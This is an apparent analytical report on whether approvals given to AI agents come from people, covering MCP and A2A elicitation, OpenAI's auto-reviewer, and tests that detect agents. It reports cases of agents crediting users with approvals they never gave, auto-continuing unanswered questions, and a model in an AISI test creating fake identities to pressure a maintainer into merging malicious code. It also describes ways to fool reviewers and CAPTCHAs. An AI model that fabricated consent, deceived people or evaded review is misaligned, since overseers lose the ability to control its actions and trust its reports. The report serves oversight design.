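The best argument for automated review is that people who must approve everything soon stop paying attention. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens at OpenAI. Most requests are mundane, such as small scripts or network calls, and a long job stalls if it stops every few minutes. Some users respond by switching off the sandbox. Others write rules that are far too broad. A sizable minority had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do. One settings file always allowed a command that starts another, unrestricted copy of Codex. Users who keep the prompts may still approve commands they don't understand.

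Anthropic found a similar trend among users of Claude Code in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong instead of approving each step. Part of the drop in approvals may occur because people who distrust the tool are less likely to become experienced users.

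Auto-review is meant to give such users an alternative to having no checks at all. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

- 9,280 actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
- 720 needed approval, and each would have interrupted the user under manual review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. It stopped and asked the user after the other 3.

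Interruptions fell from 720 to 3, a factor of 240. The researchers give a general figure of about 200 and note that the ratio depends on the setup. By late April 2026, Auto-review accounted for most use of the Codex desktop app within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed.

OpenAI's 99% approval rate comes from real requests that users had also approved, so it mainly measures how rarely the reviewer blocks actions that users would allow. A program that approved everything would reach 100%. Dangerous requests are rare in OpenAI's own traffic, so Trębacz and colleagues used artificial test cases to measure how often the reviewer approves actions it should refuse. The reviewer refused 90.3% of the actions in which an overeager agent went too far, for example by making irreversible changes. It refused 99.3% of the actions that resulted from several kinds of prompt injection, in which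 an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The figure fell to 90.2% when the researchers included other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletions. They consider most of these missed actions not serious enough to block.

These results compare well with what is known about people. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best screen, while the reviewer let through a little under 10% of the overeager actions. Because the test cases were different, we can't tell from these numbers how much better or worse a model is than a person. But a reviewer that reads the whole record every time plausibly catches more than a programmer who has already answered dozens of prompts that day.

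People and automated attackers testing OpenAI's reviewer found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues expect some errors of this kind to remain. The reviewer checks only the requests sent to it, so an agent hiding its aims could do damage inside the sandbox without being reviewed. Such an agent could also make a harmful request look harmless.

### What the server can conclude from a good decision

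If a future reviewer answered elicitations and judged them better than Tomas does, the server's operator would have no reason to object for many questions. A careful model may be better than a tired person at preventing bad deletions, if that is the aim.

The operator would still be wrong about what happened. The database company asked whether the user agreed to delete 1,240 records and received an answer that means "the user agreed", but a model had only concluded that the deletion fitted what the user wanted. If the customers turn out to have had open complaints, the company's records will show that Tomas approved the deletion, and Tomas can truthfully reply that he never saw the question. Better judgement by the model makes such disputes less frequent but doesn't help to settle them.

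The company may also have wanted a second opinion from outside the AI system. Its own agent used a model to choose the records, and Tomas's assistant used one to start the job. A reviewer that reads the same conversation can be misled by the same text. A person might remember yesterday's meeting with the complaints department and know things that aren't in the conversation.

Codex's desktop app does mark automatic reviews as such for its user, and it can show the risk level and how far the reviewer thought the user had authorised the action. OpenAI advises developers who build their own agents to record decisions and their outcomes, and to run nothing when a review is unavailable. These records are on the client's side, and an MCP server receives none of them. Settling a dispute between Tomas and the database company would depend on whether he still had his logs and was willing to share them.

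These features are less of a problem for the web page from the previous section. If a Claude Code hook returns `accept` to a URL-mode request, Claude Code skips the dialog and never opens the address, so nobody presses the "Delete" button on the page.

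## Agents that answer other agents' questions

Claude Code answers an elicitation by itself only after somebody has installed a hook, but when agents call other agents, developers sometimes build in automatic answers from the start. In May 2025, before elicitation was part of the MCP specification, a contributor proposed an early example as a sample program for MCP's Python SDK, the kit for building MCP servers and clients in Python. The proposal, pull request 626, was closed without being merged.

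In the sample, the user talks to a chat program, which calls a personal assistant, which calls a project analyst. In the log, dated 6 May, the user types "Prioritize work on my project". The prompt doesn't specify which project, so the assistant sends the chat program an elicitation, and the user types the project's name. The assistant passes the name to the analyst, which then sends the assistant an elicitation asking whether it may proceed. The assistant replies `proceed: true` without asking the user, a step that the proposal's diagram labels "auto-confirm", and the analyst returns its results.

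The risk here is low because the analyst only examines a list of issues. But the analyst receives the same reply it would if the user had agreed, and an assistant that confirms every request this way would also confirm a deletion.

A reviewer of the proposal commented that elicitation lets a worker query its supervisor, so the assistant can properly answer. The reviewer also wanted the sample to show the assistant forwarding the question to the user instead.

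Cloudflare (2026) has since published a template for forwarding. Its handler, the function that deals with incoming elicitations, has a comment marking where the developer should add code to show the request to the user and wait for a response. Until the developer adds that code, the function stops with an error. This is safer than the automatic `accept` in AWS's samples, because an unfinished client approves nothing. An agent without a handler doesn't announce support for elicitation, so the server can use its fallback.

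Even a finished handler can return a made-up answer. In FastMCP, a toolkit for MCP programs, a handler accepts the elicitation just by returning data, so the developer doesn't have to write `accept` and may not have thought about what it means.

### Who may answer in A2A

A2A began at Google and moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. It organises work into tasks. A server that needs an answer puts the task into a state called input-required, which Google's current specification, version 1.0, defines as needing "additional user input". The client continues the task by sending another message. If the database agent were an A2A server, Ines's assistant could send this:

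```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-2",
    "taskId": "task-cleanup",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [{ "text": "Yes, delete them" }]
  }
}
```

`taskId` identifies the paused task, and `parts` holds the answer. The specification defines the `role` value `ROLE_USER` as any message from the client to the server, so this value doesn't show that the user wrote the message, and an assistant that invented the answer would still be correct to use it.

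The word "user" has been vague in A2A from the beginning. In early documentation, preserved in a copy on Glama, the user could be a person or a service. Version 0.2.1 of Google's specification, from May 2025, described input-required as waiting for the "client/user". The current description of input-required mentions only the user, which sounds more like a person. But the current text still describes a client as acting for a user "or another system", so there may be no person for the client to ask.

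A2A also has no counterpart to MCP's `accept` and `decline`. The answer can be text, a file or structured data, and the server has to interpret it. If the assistant replies "Yes, but check with the complaints team first", the database agent's model could take that as permission to start.

Authentication doesn't show who answered either. The server must check the credentials that come with every request, and it uses the identity they establish to decide what the client may do. An API key or a certificate usually identifies an application. A login through OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard, can identify Ines. But the assistant sends the same credentials with "clean up the database" and "Yes, delete them". They show that the assistant may act under Ines's account, not whether she was involved in the second message.

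### Answers from people, functions and stored data

BeeAI's Agent Communication Protocol avoids the problem because it doesn't claim that a person answers an agent's requests. When the agent needs something, it sets the status of the job to `awaiting`, and the client supplies it. The client can be a person at a screen, another agent, or a system that calls the agent directly. The protocol's description compares this to keeping a human in the loop, only "more abstract". A developer who reads it at least knows not to treat the reply as human approval, but the protocol has no way to request human approval.

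Software built on A2A needs to give programmers a way to handle the input-required state. AG2, a toolkit for building agents, uses a function called `hitl_hook`, where "hitl" stands for "human in the loop". According to AG2's *Advanced*, the client calls this function when the server sends a question, then continues the same turn with whatever text the function returns. The example function waits for someone to type at the keyboard, but a function that always returned "yes" would also work, so the name doesn't guarantee that a person answered.

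Even the example that involves a person displays the fixed text "server asks input>" instead of the server's question, so somebody running it unchanged could approve a deletion without reading what they were approving. AG2 also keeps the question out of the final response, so a user who reads only the result won't learn that the server had asked for anything.

Workato's *Resume a task* describes how users of a business automation service can answer an agent's question from within a workflow. They can create a ticket for a colleague, who writes the answer in it, or send the colleague a chat message. If the workflow already contains the information, they can send it directly to the agent. The instructions list all of these as ways to obtain a "human response", and every answer goes into the same message field.

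Sending stored data makes sense when an order started the workflow and the agent requests the order number. Asking a colleague to copy the number would waste time and might introduce a typing error. It's harder to judge a workflow that answers "May I delete this customer?" from a stored field called `approved`. The agent receives the same "yes" whether a manager ticked that box for this customer yesterday or the field is true by default.

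### Does the question belong to the caller or to the person?

People who build these systems disagree about whom an input request is for. On one view, it is for the caller, which may be software. The analyst in pull request 626, for example, has no user of its own and deals only with the assistant that gave it the job. The assistant should have information about the job's purpose, so it can often answer the analyst's questions without asking a person.

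Sending every question to the user would also undo much of the benefit of delegating. Suppose an assistant calls five agents and each of them calls four more. If all 25 ask one question, the user must answer 25 questions about work they delegated so they wouldn't have to think about it. OpenAI's experience with approval prompts suggests that some users would soon look for a way to turn the questions off.

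The other view is that whoever sends an input request can count on a person's judgement in reply. xmcp's *MCP Elicitation*, a post from the makers of another toolkit, states this view most strongly, saying that the server sends its question straight to the user, "bypassing the AI model entirely". The June 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol supports this view, since its examples of `accept` are a user clicking "Submit", "OK" or "Confirm".

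There is also a good practical argument for it. The database company could have made confirmation a parameter of the original call, for the calling agent to fill in. It chose elicitation because it wanted someone else to decide. If the agent that requests a deletion can also confirm it, the extra step doesn't check the agent's decision.

xmcp's description is too strong as an account of what happens, since the message goes to the client, whose developer decides where it goes next. As an account of what the server's developer wanted, it is right about some questions and wrong about others. The name of a project is equally useful whoever supplies it. Ines's consent is useful only if it comes from Ines.

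A developer can sort most questions by considering whether the agent would still need to ask if the original call had included the answer. If the assistant had named the project at the start, the analyst would have had no reason to ask for it. But if the assistant had written "delete these 1,240 records, already confirmed", the database agent should still have asked, because the confirmation would have come from the assistant, whose judgement the question is meant to check.

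A question such as "Which customers should I keep?" is harder to classify. If the database agent deletes the records of all other customers, the answer determines what is deleted, even though the question looks like a request for information. The database company could have the agent first let any well-informed program suggest a list, and then ask a person to consent to the resulting deletion.

### Separating information from consent

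A protocol could have separate messages for requesting information and requesting consent. Any program that had the answer could reply to a request for information. A request for consent would describe the exact action and name the person or role whose consent the server needs. An agent in the middle would have to pass it on unchanged or reply that it couldn't reach anyone. That reply would show that nobody had decided, whereas today the server may receive a `decline` that looks like a refusal by the user.

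This would help honest developers, though it would not stop a dishonest agent from inventing consent. Developers currently have to guess from the wording of a question whether their agent may answer it. The personal assistant in pull request 626 could have supplied a project name it already knew and forwarded the request to proceed.

Several toolkits give server developers separate functions for requesting information and requesting approval. AG2's *Human-in-the-loop* describes one function for collecting information during a run and another that holds back a risky tool call until a person approves it. BrainBlend AI documents a toolkit called Tesseron, which uses `elicit` for questions such as "which warehouse?" and requires `confirm` for destructive actions. The `confirm` function returns true only if the client explicitly accepts. A refusal, a closed dialog and a client that can't show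 questions all count as no.

Much of the distinction is lost when Tesseron sends the question, because it turns a `confirm` into an ordinary MCP elicitation with an empty form, which the user can only accept or decline. A client could guess that an empty form is a request for consent, but the message includes no instruction to find a person, so a handler that accepts every elicitation will accept this one too.

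A2A comes closer to separating the two. Besides input-required, it has the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` for work that can't continue without authorisation. Google's examples are an agent that needs a token to call another service and an agent that needs human approval before a destructive action. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes a task that stops in this state for approval, and the client then has to obtain the authorisation.

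The approval also takes a different route. The specification calls it a credential and requires it to reach the server outside the ordinary A2A messages, unless the two sides have arranged otherwise. AG2 therefore calls the hook and carries on for input-required, but raises an error for authorisation. A hook that returns "yes" to everything isn't enough in that case, because the developer has to obtain the credential and try again.

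A2A allows a client that receives an authorisation request to turn to "another human, agent, or service", so the answer may not come from a person. A company could run a service that issues a credential for every deletion below 5,000 records, and this would comply with the protocol even when the server had asked for human approval. A2A separates requests for information from requests for authorisation, and MCP says that a user should answer, but neither protocol has a consent request that every agent along the way must either forward to a person or refuse.

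### The clean-up through two agents and a gateway

Suppose the retailer puts a data-quality agent between Ines's assistant and the database agent. Ines asks her assistant for a clean-up, and the assistant gives the job to the data-quality agent through A2A. The data-quality agent then calls the database agent through MCP. The call goes through a gateway, a program that passes messages between a company's agents and outside servers.

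The database agent sends "Delete 1,240 customer records?" The gateway delivers this unchanged to the data-quality agent. That agent puts its own A2A task into the input-required state and asks the assistant, "Shall I finish removing outdated records?" Ines told the assistant to clean up the database, so it replies "Yes, go ahead" instead of asking her. The data-quality agent translates this into `accept` with `confirm` set to true, and the gateway returns that to the database agent.

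This can go wrong without anyone lying. The data-quality agent received a message marked `ROLE_USER`, so its developer could honestly have it write "approved by user" in the log. A field in which the client declares who answered would have the same problem unless the protocol defined it carefully, because the assistant is the data-quality agent's user. The field would have to describe where the answer originally came from, and the data-quality agent doesn't have that information.

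The risk that an agent answers in a person's place grows with the number of agents between the request and that person. Suppose each agent forwards 80% of requests for confirmation and answers the rest itself. With one agent in the middle, 80% of requests reach the person. With two, 64% do (0.8 × 0.8), and with four, 41%. Every developer in the chain could still truthfully claim that their agent usually forwards requests. The calculation assumes that the agents choose independently. If they all answered the same easy questions themselves, more of the other requests would reach the person.

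Even when a question reaches Ines, its wording may have changed. The number 1,240 had disappeared one step earlier, so if the assistant had forwarded "Shall I finish removing outdated records?", she might have said yes while thinking of a few duplicate entries. Her answer would be genuine, but the database agent would wrongly take it as an answer to its own question.

Aklivity's gateway for the Model Context Protocol doesn't cause any of this, because it relays questions and answers without interpreting them. Its documentation describes elicitation as a question for the human on the other end of the agent, but the gateway delivers the message to whichever client is connected. It keeps the wording intact between the database agent and the data-quality agent, and it delivers an invented "yes" in the same way as a real one.

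AWS's gateway changes only the identifier of each request, replacing it with one of its own. The client must return the new identifier with its answer, which helps match answers to questions when several are open. But if Ines and the database company later compare their logs, the same question may have a different identifier in each, and they would need the gateway's records to connect the two.

Answers from several sources can also merge before they enter such a chain. Microsoft's Agent Host Protocol, which can carry Model Context Protocol elicitations, lets several clients share a session. Each client can read the open questions and fill in part of a form. When one client submits the form, the server receives the combined answers. Each answer has a type and a value but doesn't identify who gave it. Ines could choose the records on her phone while a script on her laptop filled in the confirmation.

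The database agent can conclude from the final `accept` that a program with valid credentials answered yes to its question. Those credentials may identify the data-quality agent or only the gateway, depending on how the gateway is set up. The database agent can't conclude that the assistant ever received the question, let alone that Ines did. A hash of the deletion ties the reply to the records the database agent asked about, but doesn't show which records anyone further up the chain had in mind.

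The speed of a reply is more useful for detecting software than for confirming that a person answered. If the database agent gets its answer after a twentieth of a second, software almost certainly gave it, because nobody reads a question that quickly. An answer after half a minute could come from Ines, two slow models, or a program designed to wait.

### Keeping track of where an answer came from

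Some protocols have room to record where an answer came from. A draft for AG-UI, which connects agents to the screens people use, lets each reply carry information about the response separately from the answer. Ushur's *H2A Profile*, a draft extension to A2A, adds a signature to a message containing the user's words. If the signature covers those words and comes from a key that only Ines controls, an agent further down the chain could detect that someone had reworded her answer. If her assistant holds the key, the signature shows only that the assistant vouched for the words.

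An unsigned note about who answered would be less useful. According to AGNTCY, A2A's guide to extensions tells agents to treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted. The database agent would therefore have no reason to believe "Ines approved this" just because the data-quality agent attached it.

*An Agent-Human Interaction Overlay for Task Protocols* (Okutomi, 2026), an individual's draft for discussion, gives a more detailed proposal. It distinguishes the participant, who is responsible for an answer, from the actor, the authenticated sender. In the clean-up, Ines could be the participant and the data-quality agent the actor. Every recorded answer identifies the participant, the actor and the question. If Ines later corrects herself, the first answer stays in the record.

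The receiver checks the sender's claims independently. It looks up in a trusted registry whether the participant is a person and still active, establishes the actor's identity from verified credentials, and ties both identities to a hash of the exact request. The database company would then have a name to go with the approval and would know that software had delivered it.

That could help in a dispute about who was responsible, but it wouldn't prove that Ines had seen the question. Okutomi allows an agent to act for a person once the receiver has verified its authority, so Ines can be the responsible participant for an answer her assistant wrote. The draft doesn't define a message format, and its accompanying public code still accepts an automated service as a participant.

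## Approvals credited to users who never gave them

The automatic answers described so far came from a setting, script or code that somebody had chosen. In 2026, users and developers also reported agents that acted on approvals nobody had given or arranged. In some cases, a model treated its own words as the user's. In others, the software around the model treated an unanswered question as answered. OpenClaw, the agent platform that can run Codex, had a different flaw, which let a program pass as the owner just by claiming to be.

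### Models that take their own words for the user's

The model behind a coding agent receives the conversation as one long text, with markers that show who wrote each part. The harness, the program that runs the model and its tools, inserts the markers. If the harness mislabels a passage, or the model ignores a correct marker, the agent can follow instructions it wrote itself.

Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, collected three cases involving Claude:

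- Dwyer had made some typos. Claude wrote that they were intentional, deployed the work anyway, and later insisted that Dwyer had said so.
- In a conversation that a user posted on Reddit, Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too" and then attributed the instruction to the user. An H100 is an expensive processor for AI work, which developers often rent.
- Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval. A commit saves a set of changes in a project's history.

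Only the last case began with a request for approval. No answer came back, and the agent continued as if the user had said yes. The harm there was probably small, since programmers can easily undo a commit and can also correct typos. Removing a server could do more damage if it held the only copy of somebody's data.

Many readers told Dwyer to give the agent less access. That would limit the damage, but Dwyer says it misses the point. A user who tells an agent to ask before every risky step relies on it to know whether an answer has arrived.

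The cause is in dispute. Dwyer first blamed the harness for labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's. Readers then reported similar mix-ups with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website, so a fault in one company's harness may not fully explain the problem. Some also noticed that it tends to appear when a conversation nears the maximum length the model can handle.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models judge who wrote a passage more by its style than by the marker around it. This supports the view that the models are at least partly responsible. The finding fits the H100 case, because "Tear down the H100 too" reads like an order from a user. It fits "Shall I commit this progress?" much less well, because that sounds like an assistant.

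The harness's records could help show whether the harness or the model was at fault. A wrong speaker marker in the text sent to the model would point to an ordinary programming error, which an engineer can correct. If the marker was right and the model still misread the speaker, correcting the harness won't help. Dwyer doesn't report a fix. A confirmation button outside the model's control would protect against both faults, because nobody would have pressed it in any of the three cases.

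### A 60-second limit in Claude Code

Claude Code's `AskUserQuestion` tool lets the model pause a task to offer the user a choice. It is separate from MCP elicitation and from permission prompts for running commands. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, work stays paused until the developer's program returns an answer.

Version 2.1.198, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates to 1 July, changed this for people using Claude Code directly. After 60 seconds without a response, the tool told the model that the user might be away and added: "Proceed using your best judgment based on the context so far." nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK*, an opinion piece based on an analysis by the developer Olaf Alders, reports that the countdown was visible only for the last 20 seconds. If a user answered only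 some of a set of questions before stepping away, Claude Code submitted the incomplete answers and the model guessed the rest.

The volunteers tested by Hossain and colleagues typically spent more than 30 seconds on a single detailed request, so someone with three or four questions could still be reading when the one-minute limit ran out.

The headline's claim that Claude Code "auto-approved actions" goes too far, because the permission prompts had no timer. But some users had switched those prompts off or put their deployment commands on a list that needs no permission. If Claude asked one of these users whether to deploy to the test site or the live one, that question was the only remaining check, and after a minute the model could choose the live site by itself. nocode.tech names no project that the timer damaged.

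None of the thirty entries in the new version's release notes mentioned the timer. On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, reported it on GitHub, where the report drew 384 approving reactions and 143 comments. Anthropic reversed the change about two days later, in version 2.1.200, and wrote in the release note that question dialogs "no longer auto-continue by default". Users can still choose a limit of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes.

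Users have to choose automatic continuation for themselves. According to Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, Claude Code reads this setting only from the user's personal file and ignores it in a project's shared settings. That is stricter than the rule for hooks, which a colleague can install for the whole project. According to Anthropic's changelog, a later version also refuses an answer from a surrounding program if the answer sets the timer through an undocumented field.

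Unlike nocode.tech, Tsukuboshi says that when the wait ends, Claude Code adopts whichever option is selected in the dialog. A preselected option might be the risky one, whereas a model that is told the user is away can still act cautiously. The model also writes the options, so if the first one is preselected, the model has in effect set the default answer to its own question.

In a Hacker News discussion, Thariq, who maintains the tool at Anthropic, took responsibility for the change and apologised. Users had complained that unexpected questions were blocking long jobs, and Anthropic's staff had liked the timer. Thariq conceded that the timer should have been optional from the start and listed in the release notes. Thariq added that the tool was never meant as "a safety gate", though some users had come to treat it as one.

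Both sides had a point. One commenter had left Claude alone with a long project and returned to find that it had stopped early on to ask a question. If the question was about a file name, a timer would have saved hours. But Claude can use the same dialog to ask where to deploy, and a single timer can't suit both kinds of question.

### Cursor and the skipped questions

Claude Code at least gave its model the accurate information that the user had not responded. Cursor, an editor with a built-in coding agent, gave its model a false statement about the user. When a question went unanswered for long enough, the agent could receive the text "Questions skipped by the user, continue with the information you already have", which is also what it would have received if the user had clicked "Skip".

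*`AskQuestion` tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (DevinBaillie, 2026) describes a problem the user first noticed overnight, when a set of four questions came back as skipped after about 44 seconds. The user then left eight more sets unanswered, and all eight came back as skipped after delays of 18 minutes to more than three hours. The delays followed no visible pattern. Sets with the same kind and number of questions took very different times to expire, and some expired while the user was working on the computer.

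At least once, the agent received the skip message while the user was still typing answers. The user finished and clicked "Continue", but the agent had already proceeded and never received the answers. Another Cursor user woke a computer from sleep to find the questions still on the screen, although the agent had already written its files and finished the job. These reports describe unwanted work and lost answers. DevinBaillie warns that the same fault could affect questions about deleting files or moving a database, but doesn't report that this has happened.

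A Cursor employee confirmed the bug and explained the cause. A connection left idle for too long could drop, which ended the waiting question with an empty result. Cursor's software translated every empty result into the message about skipping, so it reported a network fault as the user's decision. MCP's `cancel` is similarly ambiguous, but it carries no instruction to continue.

The agents made the problem worse by treating a skipped question as permission. A person who skips "Which colour should the button be?" probably doesn't mind about the colour, but skipping "May I delete these files?" is much closer to a refusal.

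DevinBaillie asked for a separate message for timed-out questions and, in the meantime, told the agent to ignore skips, repeat the question as an ordinary chat message, then stop and wait. The bug was still there in version 3.7.40, according to a second complaint from June, *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*. Since version 3.10, Cursor's agent keeps waiting for the user, and a question stays open if the connection drops.

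Cursor decided against a separate message because, with this change, a skip should no longer happen without a click. The change is the better fix for this fault because the user still gets to answer. But if another fault produces an empty result, the agent may again be unable to tell it from a real skip. A separate message would have covered that case too, and Cursor could have made both changes.

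### OpenClaw and the owner label

OpenClaw reserves some operations for its owner, so it has to establish whether each request comes from the owner, usually without asking anybody. Up to version 2026.4.21, the part of OpenClaw that handles MCP requests from programs on the same computer identified the owner by a header, a line of information sent with the request that the sender can write. A program without the owner's rights could present itself as the owner and use the reserved operations, and OpenClaw would have credited the owner with a request that the owner knew nothing about.

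The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-44118 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2026-44118* (2026) gives 6 May as the publication date and rates the severity at 8.5 out of 10. An attacker needed some existing access to the computer and couldn't use the flaw directly over the internet. OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *OpenClaw*, describes what a program could do but doesn't report that anyone did it.

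In version 2026.4.22, OpenClaw stopped using the header to identify the owner. It now issues one secret token to the owner's programs and a different one to others, and decides who the owner is only by which token came with the request. According to the advisory, the sender could forge the header, and the tokens fix this. NVD's *CVE-2026-44118 Detail* confusingly calls the tokens themselves forgeable.

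Like a `responder` field that the client fills in, the header could be falsified, and attackers had a reason to do so because it gave access to the reserved operations. A token is harder to fake, but if the owner's assistant holds it, OpenClaw will accept the assistant's requests whether or not the owner knows about them.

Mondoo's *CVE-2026-32035* describes another problem with the same check in OpenClaw, this time in voice conversations on Discord. The code left out the flag that shows whether the speaker is the owner, and OpenClaw took a missing flag to mean "yes". Other people in the voice channel could therefore use tools reserved for the owner. A safer program would treat a missing flag as "no".

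Averlon's *CVE-2026-41329* describes another flaw involving the owner flag, which let attackers bypass OpenClaw's sandbox. OSV's *CVE-2026-44991* (2026) describes one configuration that let non-owners run owner-only commands. Since four such flaws have appeared in different parts of the program, it seems risky to have each part determine separately who the owner is.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

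People can also mistake software for other people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models solve a cybersecurity challenge. During the test, one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against cyber misuse. A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found that the model had wrongly described the people it targeted as simulated. The project was safe because the maintainer examined the code. A rule that accepted any change with two supporters would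 not have protected it, because one agent could have posed as both.

### How often this happens

These reports don't show how often false approvals happen in ordinary use. To calculate that rate, we would need to know how many occurred and how many times one could have occurred. Dwyer saw Claude confuse the speakers a few times in one day and then not again for months, but doesn't give the number of conversations. The 384 reactions on GitHub show how many people objected to Claude Code's timer, but some of those people may never have had a question time out.

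DevinBaillie's eight tests all produced a false skip. This suggests that, on that computer and with that version of Cursor, a question left open for several hours would usually expire. The tests don't show how often users leave questions open for that long. For about three days, Claude Code's timer applied to every unanswered question, so the number of cases depends on how many people were away from their desks during that time.

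AISI reports that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one. But these figures include unsanctioned actions of every kind, and most of those actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. The figures also come from one hard challenge under unusual conditions, and AISI declines to estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

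The public reports probably miss many cases. Dwyer suspects that people notice a misattributed instruction only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. If the agent approves a step that the user would have approved anyway, the user has no reason to complain.

Company records may not help either. Suppose a company finds 500 skipped questions in its records from the old version of Cursor. Its employees could have skipped all 500 or none, because the text is the same in both cases. The company could measure the problem only if the software recorded what ended each question, such as a click, a timer, a script or a lost connection.

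## Human tests and proof-of-personhood credentials

A server could also judge for itself whether a person answered, without relying on the client's labels or logs. In MCP's form mode, the server receives only the finished reply, so it has almost no evidence to go on. If it sends the user to its own web page, it can record how the visitor types, scrolls and clicks, or set a puzzle designed to stop software. Much of the evidence on such tests comes from survey researchers, who need to know whether the strangers they pay to fill in web forms are people.

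### An automated survey respondent

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested a program that completes online surveys without human help. Before each survey, the program received an invented person's age, education, income and home state. It also kept a record of its answers so that later ones would be consistent with earlier ones. Westwood gave it 20 attention checks, questions that survey companies include to catch people who answer without reading. It took each check 300 times, each time as a different invented person, and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%.

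The program also hid that it was not human. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It declined 97.7% of the tasks that were easy for a model but too hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

Westwood had instructed the model to answer as a person would, but agents in the experiments in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) often said that they were AI and refused surveys that were not intended for them. An approval page could therefore ask visitors whether they are AI agents. The question is easy to add and would catch some automation that nobody meant to hide. Like a `responder` field, it doesn't work against anyone who wants to deceive the server.

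Small open models can also pass attention checks. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) ran three of them on a single computer, 200 times each. All three passed the checks on the survey's question pages in every run.

So far, few real survey answers seem to come from such agents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by the survey company Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, and around 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detection tool had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. A trial of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 2.4%, so false alarms alone could explain the flagged responses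 from the 12 companies. The tool may also miss agents unlike the five in the trial. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outside researchers examine the tool.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood's program only completed surveys that somebody handed to it. To earn money from surveys, an agent would also need an account with a credible history and would have to pass checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys. One of them works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their criticism is fair, but *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns that today's low numbers are a poor guide to the future because agents have become so cheap to run.

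An account's history offers less protection when somebody asks to delete 1,240 customers. Ines has a genuine history with the database company, and any request an assistant makes from her browser comes with that history.

### How agents type and scroll

When an answer is just "yes", its wording can't show whether a person wrote it. Wording isn't much help with longer answers either. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that detectors of AI-written text did little better than chance when an agent imitated a whole respondent. The agents' behaviour across the survey still made them somewhat detectable.

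*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, with 56 students. All of them booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum on a test website. A classifier trained on their typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished the agents from the students, and from one another, with almost no errors. Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one of the seven agents.

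The result is convincing for those seven agents, whose makers had little reason to disguise them. But the classifier was trained on earlier runs of the same agents, and the researchers warn that future agents may behave more like people. Westwood's program already imitated human typing and reading speed.

A page with a single "Delete" button also gives the server much less to observe than a flight booking does. Requiring the user to type the repository's name, as GitHub does, would at least produce some typing to examine. A study of students at one university provides little evidence about people who dictate their text or use a screen reader. A server could easily mistake these users for software and refuse a genuine approval.

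### CAPTCHAs on an approval page

A CAPTCHA is a test that should be easy for people and hard for programs. In July 2025, users noticed that ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had introduced that month, could pass one common kind. Dexerto's *ChatGPT has officially passed the ‘I Am Not a Robot’ captcha test* quotes the agent's running commentary: "Now I'll click the 'Verify you are human' checkbox". The agent was doing a task for a human user, but it ticked the box itself. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) classes the case as a hazard because nobody had found any harm.

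Harder puzzles still stop many agents. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90% on plain pages, 79% on pages with distracting material and 62% of a harder set. For eight of the ten kinds, the researchers also tried accepting a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with solving the puzzle. Under this stricter rule, Opus fell from 88% to 24%, and the best score was 45%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. As in the study of browsing agents, the visitor's behaviour was more revealing than the answer.

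*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents and people on the same 4,000 puzzles. Three commercial models solved between 49% and 69%, and two people averaged 94%. If 100 people and 100 agents each had to solve one such puzzle on an approval page, about 94 people would pass, along with 69 agents if they used the best of those models. People would then make up 58% of those who passed, compared with 50% of those who arrived, so a solved puzzle is weak evidence of a person.

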